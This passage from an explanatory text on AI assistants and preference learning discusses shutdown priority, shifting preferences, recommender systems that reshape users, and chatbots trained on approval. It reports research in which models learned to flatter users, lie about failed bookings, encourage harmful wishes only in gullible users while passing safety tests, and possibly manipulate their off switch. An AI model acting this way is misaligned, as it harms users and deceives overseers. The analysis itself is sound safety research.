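Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the order strict priority. The assistant compares plans by obedience first, and by usefulness only when they are equally obedient, so no amount of useful work can justify ignoring the order. A finite bonus for obeying wouldn't guarantee this, because enough useful tasks could outweigh it. For example, eleven tasks worth 10 points each would outweigh a bonus of 100. An infinite bonus would make every obedient plan infinitely good, so the assistant couldn't choose between them.

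They warn that an assistant may not learn this priority from people's choices. If the data don't record whether someone had asked for a shutdown, the assistant learns only whether people usually prefer it on or off. Their model also leaves out time, and they acknowledge that an assistant that plans ahead might accept a loss now to manipulate the off switch later. They leave open how to build such a system.

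Strict priority suits an order to shut down because the order is clear, but a strict ban on killing anyone could stop an assistant from ever driving, since every journey carries some risk. Even with a shutdown order, a self-driving car should pull over before it switches off, and it should not take the order from a toddler. Benavoli and colleagues point out that an aircraft's autopilot can hand over to a qualified pilot, but a system with nobody to take over needs a safe way to stop.

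For a dinner assistant, stopping is easy and safe. If Alice tells it to stop managing her diet, it should stop, even if it is 99% sure she will regret it. She can then order the burger herself. The drawback is that the assistant can't hold her to the diet, which is what she originally asked it to do.

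## Preferences that change while the assistant is learning

After three weeks on a diet, Alice may order the burger because she now wants something different from what she wanted at the start, rather than by mistake or out of temptation. The founding model does not allow her preferences to change in this way.

An assistant that assumes a fixed θ is slow to notice a real change. Suppose that 95% of the time Alice picks the meal she values more, and the assistant has seen her order salad on twenty nights. If she then starts to put taste first, each burger cancels out only one salad, so it takes twenty burgers to return the assistant to its initial estimate. If the assistant instead allows a 2% chance each night that her priorities have flipped, one burger raises its probability that she now puts taste first to 29%, and a second raises it to 89%. But it would reach the same 89% if she still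 put health first and had picked the burger by mistake both times, so it needs a realistic estimate of how often people change.

### The same question on different days

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to make the same moral choices several times over a few days. In each, they chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and whether they had committed violent crimes.

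Participants compared 60 pairs of patients in each session. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details in a new order each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. The 132 who completed all five sessions took about eight days on average.

On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the predictions matched, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

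Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes weren't just random noise, because people were less consistent on pairs they found difficult and when they weighed more features. The link with difficulty is weak evidence, because a noisily rational person with fixed preferences would show it too. With β = 1, she would give different answers on two occasions 39% of the time if the options differed by one point, but only 9% of the time if they differed by three. The growing disagreement between sessions is better evidence of change, because random slips would make two sessions' models disagree as much after a day as after a week.

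The researchers then sorted participants by whether they repeated their answers and whether the models of their sessions agreed. The 147 people who were steady in both respects increasingly relied on whichever feature mattered most to them, as did 49 people who repeated their answers but whose models shifted. Another 55 often changed their answers but kept weighing many features in much the same way. The remaining 153 were unsteady in both respects, and the importance they gave to each feature kept shifting.

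These patterns have more than one explanation. Someone who ends up looking only at the years of life gained may have worked out what matters to her, in which case her later answers are the better guide. Or she may be tired and taking a shortcut, in which case her earlier answers are better. Someone whose priorities keep shifting may be answering carelessly, or may not have formed a view yet. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons. Giving more weight to recent choices helps when someone's values have really changed, but it would make an assistant worse at helping someone who was merely getting tired.

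The changes also made people harder to predict. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady in both respects than for people who were steady in both. For the unsteady group, a model trained on one session also became less accurate over the following sessions in three of four tests.

The choices were hypothetical, the participants weren't doctors, and a few days is a short time for values to change. No AI system was trying to influence the participants, so any real changes had other causes.

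### Learning what her actions mean

An assistant can still learn to help when a person's preferences change for reasons unrelated to it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove this for a repeated game. In each round, the person has a preference that only she can see. She acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both see the reward. Her preference can change erratically from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins, so neither player can affect it.

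The assistant has to learn what Alice's actions mean, but it doesn't have to predict her next preference. If she always asks for "something light" when she wants salad and "something filling" when she wants a burger, an assistant that has learned this can serve her well however often her mood changes. The researchers therefore compare the pair's total reward with what they would have earned using the best fixed code, which consists of one rule for her actions and one for the assistant's responses.

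They construct an efficient learning method for each player. The person's method rarely changes its code, and the assistant's method adapts quickly when the code changes. In the long run, the pair is guaranteed to earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best code's average reward. If the best code would earn 0.9 points a round, they earn at least about 0.57.

The total shortfall below that level grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. If the players agree beforehand on how to announce changes of code, it grows only as √T. Over 10,000 rounds, these expressions come to 1,000 and 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. In both cases, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

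The factor of 1 − 1/e comes from the difficulty of finding a good code. In the simplest case, the person has k signals and the assistant chooses one response for each. Every response suits some of her preferences, and a new response adds less when earlier ones already cover most of those preferences. If the assistant always adds the response that suits the most uncovered preferences, each addition closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best set of k responses. After k additions, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

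Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless RP and NP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. A dinner assistant with six dishes could get around this limit by checking every code. The guarantee also requires both players to follow their methods, which is a bigger obstacle because Alice is unlikely to follow hers when she orders dinner.

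### When preferences respond to the game

The guarantee fails if the person's next preference can depend on what has already happened. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show this with a guessing game in which there are N possible preferences but the person has only N − 1 signals. The pair scores 1 if the assistant names her preference and 0 if it doesn't. An opponent who knows how both of them tend to play chooses her preference in each round to keep their score low.

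Suppose the possible preferences are salad, burger and curry, and she has two signals. To succeed more than half the time when she prefers salad, the pair needs a signal to which the assistant answers "salad" more than half the time. They need the other signal for burger, because the assistant can't give two different answers to the same signal more than half the time each. No signal is left for curry, so the pair always succeeds at most half the time with at least one preference, and the opponent chooses that preference.

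In hindsight, though, one of the three preferences must have come up in at most a third of the rounds. A fixed code that ignored it would have been right in at least two thirds. The pair therefore expects to lose at least 2/3 − 1/2, or 1/6 of a point per round, which is 100 points over 600 rounds. With N preferences, the loss per round is at least

(N − 1)/N − 1/2 = (N − 2)/(2N)

and this approaches half a point as N grows. More practice doesn't help, because the opponent adapts too.

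This is a worst case that doesn't describe an ordinary person. Alice's tastes may respond to what the assistant serves, but they don't shift to whichever dish it is least likely to guess. If she comes to like whatever she eats often, she gets easier to predict. The proof shows that no method can cope with every way preferences might respond. It doesn't show how well a method could cope with the ways people's preferences usually respond.

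The more encouraging theorem doesn't cover Alice either if the assistant affects her tastes at all. Its scoring method would then be questionable too, because it scores each round by her preference in that round. An assistant could therefore score well by making her easier to please.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues study this possibility with a model called a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. At each step, the world is in some state s and the person has some θ. The assistant takes an action a, and a transition rule

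T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of each next state and each next θ. In this model, θ can include beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each possible θ has its own reward function, which can score any step, even one at which the person has a different θ. An earlier self can therefore judge what happens to a later one, and the other way round.

In this model, the assistant influences someone if the probabilities of her future θs differ from what they would have been if it had done nothing. To keep the question simple, Carroll and colleagues assume the assistant already knows every reward function and exactly how its actions change the person.

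In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The two versions of Bob score the actions as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob doesn't want to see this material even if he becomes someone who likes it. Influenced Bob wants it shown even if he stops liking it. No plan is best for both of them, so the designer has to decide whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide:

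| Objective | Whose evaluation it uses | What it recommends for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | Show them, if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Show them |
| Initial reward | Bob as he is at the start | Do nothing, unless he already likes them |
| Natural-shifts reward | Bob as he would have been without the system | Do nothing |
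| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step, with influence forbidden | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, looking one step ahead | Do nothing, unless he already likes them |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Bob the designer considers right | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every Bob that the system could bring about | Do nothing |

Five of these leave original Bob alone, but each has problems in other cases.

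### Making people easier to please

Real-time reward can favour changing a person against his wishes, even though it sounds reasonable to judge each moment by the preferences he has at the time. Over three steps, doing nothing gives Bob 30 points, while showing him conspiracy theories throughout gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The system therefore shows him the theories and turns him into someone he didn't want to be. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have nearly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

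An assistant can influence a person's preferences without persuading her. The researchers describe a cooking game in which a player enjoys some jobs more than others, and doing a job makes her like it more. Every soup needs three deliveries of onions and one plate. A player who enjoys only carrying plates gets 1 point of enjoyment per soup, while one who enjoys only carrying onions gets 3. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has a reason to stand in front of the plates until the player gives up and carries onions.

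A defender of real-time reward might say that original Bob should give a much lower score to a video that will change him. Over ten steps, showing him conspiracy theories throughout is worth 800 and doing nothing is worth 100, so he would have to score the first video below −800 to stop the assistant from showing them. But influenced Bob could exaggerate his scores too, and each could keep exaggerating further to outweigh the other. Adding their scores also assumes that a point is worth the same to both of them, which some philosophers and economists dispute.

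Final reward gives the system even more freedom. People often judge an experience better in hindsight, which is a reason to ask them at the end. But Bob's hindsight depends on what the system has done to him. Showing him conspiracy theories is the best plan even if there is only one step, because it changes him into someone who gives that step 100 points. An assistant that aimed for Alice's approval at the end could stop encouraging her to eat well and instead soothe her worries about her health, leaving her satisfied and perhaps even grateful. Chatbots are usually trained on a similar objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, and researchers have found chatbots flattering their raters.

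A designer who treats Bob's current θ as part of the state of the world, with a single reward function that depends on it, still has to choose an objective. Carroll and colleagues argue that the obvious way to do this scores each step by Bob's θ at that step, which is real-time reward again. Once designers have chosen an objective, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with fixed rewards, but the rewriting doesn't help them choose.

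### Derek becomes a poet

Under initial reward, the system optimizes only for what Bob wants when it first interacts with him. This prevents it from turning him into a conspiracy theorist if he isn't one yet. But if he already is one, the system will keep him that way, and if he loses interest by chance, it will convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Retraining the system on his latest preferences may not help, because the influenced Bob will ask for more of the same.

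Maximizing initial reward can also cause preference changes that the objective ignores. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Because the assistant evaluates everything by his initial ambition, it motivates him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him, even though he comes to hate that life and scores it at −10 per step. The objective neither rewards nor penalizes the change in his preferences, which happens because he is living the life he originally wanted.

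Natural-shifts reward does no better here. It avoids lock-in by using the preferences a person would have had without the system, which allows for growing up and changing one's mind. But without the assistant, Derek would have gone on wishing he were a poet, so the assistant still pushes him into poetry under this objective. Under final reward, the assistant keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops. He then goes back to wishing he were a poet, and so approves of all the writing he did.

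The assistant may not be wrong to help Derek start. He knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, and people can reasonably care about more than happiness. The assistant's behavior is much harder to defend when it keeps pushing him after he has tried the life and wants to stop.

Under privileged reward, the designer would decide which Derek is right. Evans and colleagues did something like this when they treated Alice's long-term values as real and her discounting as a weakness. The result is fine if the designer chooses well. But the designer could plausibly choose the Derek who wants to be a poet, and Derek would still end up a miserable poet.

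### The same numbers, a different story

Carroll and colleagues also show that the choice can't depend on the numbers alone. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or do nothing. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but when she is energised she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The actions, scores and transitions are exactly the same as in Bob's example.

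Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. If they are right, no objective that uses only the numbers can give the correct answer in both cases. Others would say the trainer should respect a tired person's wish to be left in peace, so even Diana's case is debatable.

The model gives the two stories identical numbers, but they differ in ways it leaves out. The nudge to exercise has an open purpose, while conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs. Diana may also have wanted to become more energetic, whereas Bob never wanted to become a conspiracy theorist. Diana's wish would be a preference about which preferences to have, like Frankfurt's second-order desires. The model can represent such preferences only indirectly, because its reward functions score the system's actions and not the change from one self to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that scoring such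 changes directly might better capture which kinds of influence are legitimate. A fuller description of the person might therefore supply what the model is missing.

### How far ahead to plan

A designer could also try to limit influence by changing the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the system adds up rewards. In Bob's case, a short horizon works better. Compared with doing nothing, the first video loses 110 points, and each later one gains 90. A system that maximises real-time reward will therefore leave him alone if its horizon is one or two steps, but will influence him if it is three or more.

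Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where the person has two possible selves, nothing is random, and the change cannot be reversed. If the changed person can give a higher long-run average reward than the original could, every best plan under real-time reward will change her once the horizon is long enough. This is because the reward lost in changing her is limited, while the reward gained keeps growing as the horizon lengthens. A short horizon also rules out influence that takes many steps to work, since the system never gets far enough in training to try it.

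Clickbait shows the opposite danger. Suppose a trusting reader gives a clickbait headline 3 points and ordinary news 2. Clickbait disappoints her, so whatever she reads next is worth 2 points less, while ordinary news restores her trust. A myopic system, which considers only the current day's points, picks clickbait every day and collects 12 points over ten days (3 on the first day and 1 on each of the others). Ordinary news would have earned 20. The numbers are invented, but in Carroll and colleagues' version too, a myopic system harms the reader because it ignores how each choice affects later days.

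A longer horizon fixes most of this. With these numbers, a system that plans for exactly ten days will show news for nine days and clickbait on the tenth, when the lost trust no longer affects its score. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a horizon long enough to account for lost trust may also be long enough for the system to find ways of making people addicted. Carroll and colleagues say it is still an open question whether real recommender systems discover such harmful strategies.

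No horizon is safe in general. The researchers construct an artificial example in which influencing the person is the best plan for every odd horizon but no even one.

### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose two objectives. One, constrained real-time reward, permits only plans under which a person's preferences develop as they would have without the system. This protects both Bob and Derek, but it would also stop an assistant from explaining nutrition to Alice if the explanation might change what she wants to eat. Therapists and teachers are useful largely because they change people. In most of the researchers' examples, this objective only allows the system to do nothing.

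The other, ParetoUD, allows influence if every possible self approves of the result. A plan π passes the test if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ(π) is the total reward that the person with preferences θ expects from the plan, and Θ contains every θ that the system could bring about. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. Among the plans that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing plan is better for one self without being worse for another. Under each of the other seven objectives, the system can leave at least one self worse off than if it had never existed.

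For Bob, only inaction passes. Influenced Bob scores each showing of conspiracy theories 200 points higher than doing nothing, but original Bob scores it 110 points lower. Original Bob's objection is enough to rule this out, however much influenced Bob gains. Diana has the same numbers, so her trainer can't nudge her either.

A plan can pass only if all the selves agree on it. If one Alice cares about health and the other about taste, the assistant may replace her burger with a healthier one that tastes just as good, but not with a salad. Every self that the assistant could bring about has a veto, so a more persuasive assistant faces more vetoes and can do less. If it could turn Alice into someone who hated all advice, for example, that Alice could forbid it from giving any. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at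 all.

The rule can also be too permissive. In another of their examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. All the possible Charlies would rather drink two units than one, so the plan passes. But Charlie scored his day at −1 before he was frightened and scores it at −5 afterward, because he now worries and still misses his target. The rule does not count this harm because each possible Charlie judges both the plan and the alternative with his own level of anxiety.

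The test also depends on what counts as inaction, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge is hard to define in practice. Suppose Alice tells the assistant to order a burger. If inaction means that the assistant doesn't exist, she would order the burger herself, so the assistant's order only saves her the trouble and neither Alice objects. If inaction means that the assistant ignores her message and she goes without, the Alice who cares about health prefers inaction and vetoes the order.

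## Chat assistants trained on users' approval

An assistant that tells Alice she deserves the burger may get a better rating than one that reminds her of the diet. This matters because companies partly train chatbots on what people think of an answer just after reading it. The training can go wrong in three steps:

1. The developer treats approval in the moment as if it were θ, the thing the person actually values.
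2. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answers that people approved of.
3. The chatbot finds answers that win approval without helping, such as flattery or false reassurance, so approval keeps rising after the benefit has stopped.

In an invented example, a chatbot can give Alice a confusing answer, a clear and honest one, or a clear and flattering one. She approves of the confusing answer 20% of the time, the honest one 60% and the flattering one 75%. A week later, she would still endorse them 20%, 55% and 30% of the time, respectively. Moving from the confusing answer to the honest one raises both figures, but moving from the honest answer to the flattering one raises approval by 15 points and lowers endorsement by 25. A developer who saw only the approval figures would think both changes were improvements.

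### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This eagerness to please is usually called *sycophancy*. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

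OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, described the training in more detail. OpenAI scores a model's answers on several things at once, including whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score's influence, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

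A small shift in weight can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main score but 3 points lower on users' ratings. If the main score has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.2 points (0.8 − 0.6). At 70%, it loses by 0.2 (0.7 − 0.9).

We don't know how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports training the same update without those ratings.

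OpenAI's tests also missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

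The trial with users was a poor check on this particular update because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on those measures whether or not it had become more helpful.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when users seemed to like the model. It would also give some updates to volunteers first and announce even subtle changes. In its first account, it had promised to let users choose among several personalities. That choice helps people whose tastes differ from the default, but someone who enjoys flattery could choose the most flattering personality.

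### Learning whom to mislead

Researchers had already produced more extreme behaviour in simulations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and provided the feedback. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

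They chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
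| Advice about trying something harmful | Advice that led them to try it, because the simulation made the experience pleasant | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers found the same pattern in larger models from another family, Gemma-2.

A model would be expected to learn to give bad advice if every user rewarded it, so Williams and colleagues made most users in the therapy conversations reward good advice. The rest still rewarded encouragement, and their backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while advising everyone else appropriately. It could also do this when their backgrounds did not mention gullibility,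 as long as something else set them apart.

Training on approval favours a model that gives bad advice only to the users who approve of it. Suppose 98% of users approve only of good advice and the other 2% approve only of bad advice. Giving everyone good advice earns 98% approval, and giving everyone bad advice earns 2%. A model that can tell the users apart and gives each the advice they approve of earns 100%. The company would see average approval rise by two points, with no sign that the model was now harming one user in fifty.

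Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could have given a developer false confidence.

The second approach was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions, including one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political conversations, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the filter let through. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling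 instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original. Any difference disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible. Those tests use general questions, but the models had learned to misbehave only with particular people. A developer could check the training conversations for the problem, but outsiders usually can't see them.

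This early result involved no real users, and the researchers acknowledged that some of their simulated feedback was unrealistic. It shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often companies' training does so. In a later real case, user ratings probably contributed to flattery by an updated version of GPT-4o. OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out gullible users, but such targeting is much harder to notice than a general change in tone.

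A later test of a company's own training tools found weaker pressure towards harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 prompts that invited a chatbot to take over a user's judgement, for example by deciding a moral question for her. They generated 32 answers to each prompt with Claude Sonnet 4.5, then scored them with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share that took over the user's judgement. The reward model did not encourage this behaviour, as raw user ratings might have, but it didn't reliably discourage it either.

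### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots side with their users and how this affects people. The 11 models they tested, including GPT-4o, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from posters whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Newer models may behave differently.

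The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. Half got a version that endorsed their actions, and the other half got one that disapproved.

After eight exchanges, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants often described flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In another experiment, people trusted an answer less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

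The study had no neutral chatbot, so these percentages compare flattery with disapproval, and some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Nobody had independently judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues measured reactions straight after the conversation, so they don't know whether anyone later regretted following the chatbot's advice.

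### Approval and regret in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for signs of regret in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models classify and summarise the conversations instead of reading them. They looked for three ways a conversation could harm someone's ability to run her own life:

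- It could leave her with false beliefs.
- It could replace her moral judgement with the chatbot's.
- It could lead her to act against her own values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

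The researchers also looked for signs that something had gone wrong, since a risk of harm doesn't mean that harm occurred. Someone who asks Claude to write a message to her boyfriend, for example, may be happy with the result. The researchers found evidence that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their values in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

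To see whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 that people had rated between late 2024 and late 2025:

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had acted against her values | Well below average |
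| Signs that the user had made a moral judgement that wasn't her own | Well below average |

Some of the people who acted against their values had sent their partners or relatives messages that Claude had written. Afterwards they wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." By contrast, most people who had adopted false beliefs still held them. Some had ended relationships or lost money over these beliefs but expressed no regret.

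This comes close to showing that people approve of harmful answers and regret them later, but the study didn't follow the same people over time, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. The low ratings in the last two rows also partly reflect how the researchers identified these cases, because expressions of regret were among the signs they used. A user who has just said that the chatbot made her do something stupid is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The result for false beliefs doesn't have this problem, and it is more worrying for anyone who hopes that users will eventually correct their own ratings.

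The above-average ratings for risky conversations are also open to interpretation. People may like being misled, or they may like having decisions made for them. The researchers mention the second possibility and say that deferring to a chatbot isn't necessarily harmful. They also couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

### Do these cases test the cooperative approach?

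Chat assistants trained on users' approval mostly don't play an assistance game. In an assistance game, a user's rating would be evidence about what she values, but training on approval makes the rating itself the goal. The trained assistant may ask questions and adapt to the user, but it usually has no explicit belief about her preferences and no separate objective of satisfying them.

An assistant that treated ratings as evidence of whether its advice helped could allow for the effect of flattery. Suppose it starts by assigning a 50% probability to its advice having helped Alice. If the advice was blunt, she would give a thumbs-up 80% of the time when it helped and 30% when it didn't, so a thumbs-up raises the probability to about 73%. If the advice was flattering, she would give a thumbs-up 90% of the time when it helped and 80% when it didn't, so a thumbs-up raises the probability only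 to about 53%. The assistant would learn little from flattering her, and would have no reason to do it just for the rating.

This depends on having the right human model. If the assistant assumed that Alice's ratings depended only on whether it had helped her, it would conclude that flattery helped her most. It would then behave much like a chatbot trained on approval, even though it was acting on its estimate of her θ. These cases show that a wrong human model would defeat the cooperative approach, but they don't refute the approach itself.

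Learning about each person isn't enough to prevent the problem either. The model trained by Williams and colleagues distinguished between users, and it used this ability to identify those it could please by encouraging harm. If an assistant's goal was Alice's thumbs-up rather than her benefit, more detailed information about her would make it more manipulative instead of more helpful.

### What ratings are still good for

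Developers still have good reason to use users' ratings. OpenAI considers them often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. If code crashes or a recipe leaves out the oven temperature, the user is likely to notice and has no reason to pretend otherwise. The low ratings from Claude users who had acted against their values also suggest that people report harm when they recognise it. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattery raised quality ratings by only about half a point on a seven-point scale, so a large difference in usefulness could outweigh it.

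Negative ratings can also mislead. In the simulated booking task, users gave a thumbs-down when the model admitted that the tool had failed, which taught the model to hide failures. The users were reacting to the failure and could not tell that the model was being honest.

Ratings are therefore most useful when the person can check the answer before she rates it, and least useful when she has to guess how things will turn out and the chatbot can influence her guess. The obvious fix is to ask her for the rating later, once she knows how things turned out.

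### Rating the outcome instead of the conversation

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a simulated shop. A chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. Her benefit was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if she bought something that didn't meet her requirement. If it did, her benefit was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by what she paid. For example, if she paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400, her benefit was 0.8.

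They describe the two kinds of rating with two averages:

value before the outcome = E[U(s; θ)], with s drawn from her belief after the conversation

value after the outcome = E[U(s; θ)], with s drawn from a separate model of the world

Here s is the state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and U(s; θ) is how well things would turn out for her in that state. The chatbot can raise the first average by making her belief too optimistic, but this doesn't raise the second, because the separate model doesn't take the conversation as input.

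Suppose a customer wants an 8K television and the shop has none. The chatbot convinces her that there is a 90% chance that one of its sets is 8K. Buying that set would be worth 1 to her if it were 8K and no cheaper set would do, and −1 if it were not 8K. The purchase looks worth 0.8 to her (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1), and she leaves happy, but once she discovers the truth, it is worth −1. An honest chatbot would have left her with 0, which is less than the 0.8 she expected when she bought the set but more than the −1 she ended up with.

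Ideally, she would use the television before rating the chatbot. To avoid the delay and the harm of letting people make real mistakes, Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate what would happen after each purchase. The simulated customer who had talked to the chatbot then rated it, knowing the simulated outcome. The simulation could be wrong about the world, but the chatbot would gain nothing by deceiving the customer about it.

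When the researchers trained a small model on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their real benefit fell below zero. The model learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When it was trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and benefit both rose, and the benefit ended above zero. The researchers found similar results for restaurant recommendations and advice about university courses. In a study with real people, participants got better results from the model trained with simulated outcomes and were more satisfied with it.

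This is good evidence for delayed ratings where the outcome is easy to recognise, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. It is much harder to simulate what will happen if someone sends an angry message to her sister, or to say which outcome she should prefer. Raters also can't learn from a simulation about consequences it leaves out.

Waiting for real outcomes has different problems. Many people won't answer a question about a conversation they had last month, and those who had the worst experience may have stopped using the service. Good advice can turn out badly through bad luck. Someone who has adopted a false belief may be just as pleased with the chatbot a month later, as many of the Claude users might have been. And if the chatbot has changed what a user wants, the later rating will reflect the changed preferences, which is why maximizing final reward meant showing Bob conspiracy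 theories.

Wednesday morning might be a good time to ask Alice about Tuesday's burger, when she is no longer hungry and can remember how she felt. The assistant could ask again after a month, when she might notice a pattern that she missed in any single meal. If the two ratings disagreed, the conflict would be useful evidence that an assistant trained on only one of them would miss.

In its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon recognise. But training a chatbot to maximise next month's approval rewards answers that keep people pleased for a month. A company could instead keep some delayed ratings out of training and use them only to decide whether to release an update. That would give the company a check that the model had not been trained to pass, which the trial of the GPT-4o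 update did not provide.

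## Proposals to learn something other than present preferences

Asking Alice about a burger the next morning and again a month later is useful because her answer might change. But some people would give the same answer every time because they stopped wanting anything else long ago.

Suppose Rosa left school at thirteen to look after her younger brothers. She is now forty and keeps house for her father, who controls the money. She tells her AI assistant that she is content, and asks it only for cheap recipes and help planning the housework. A nearby college then starts a free evening course for adults who missed out on school. Should the assistant mention the course, encourage her to take it, or help only with what she asks for?

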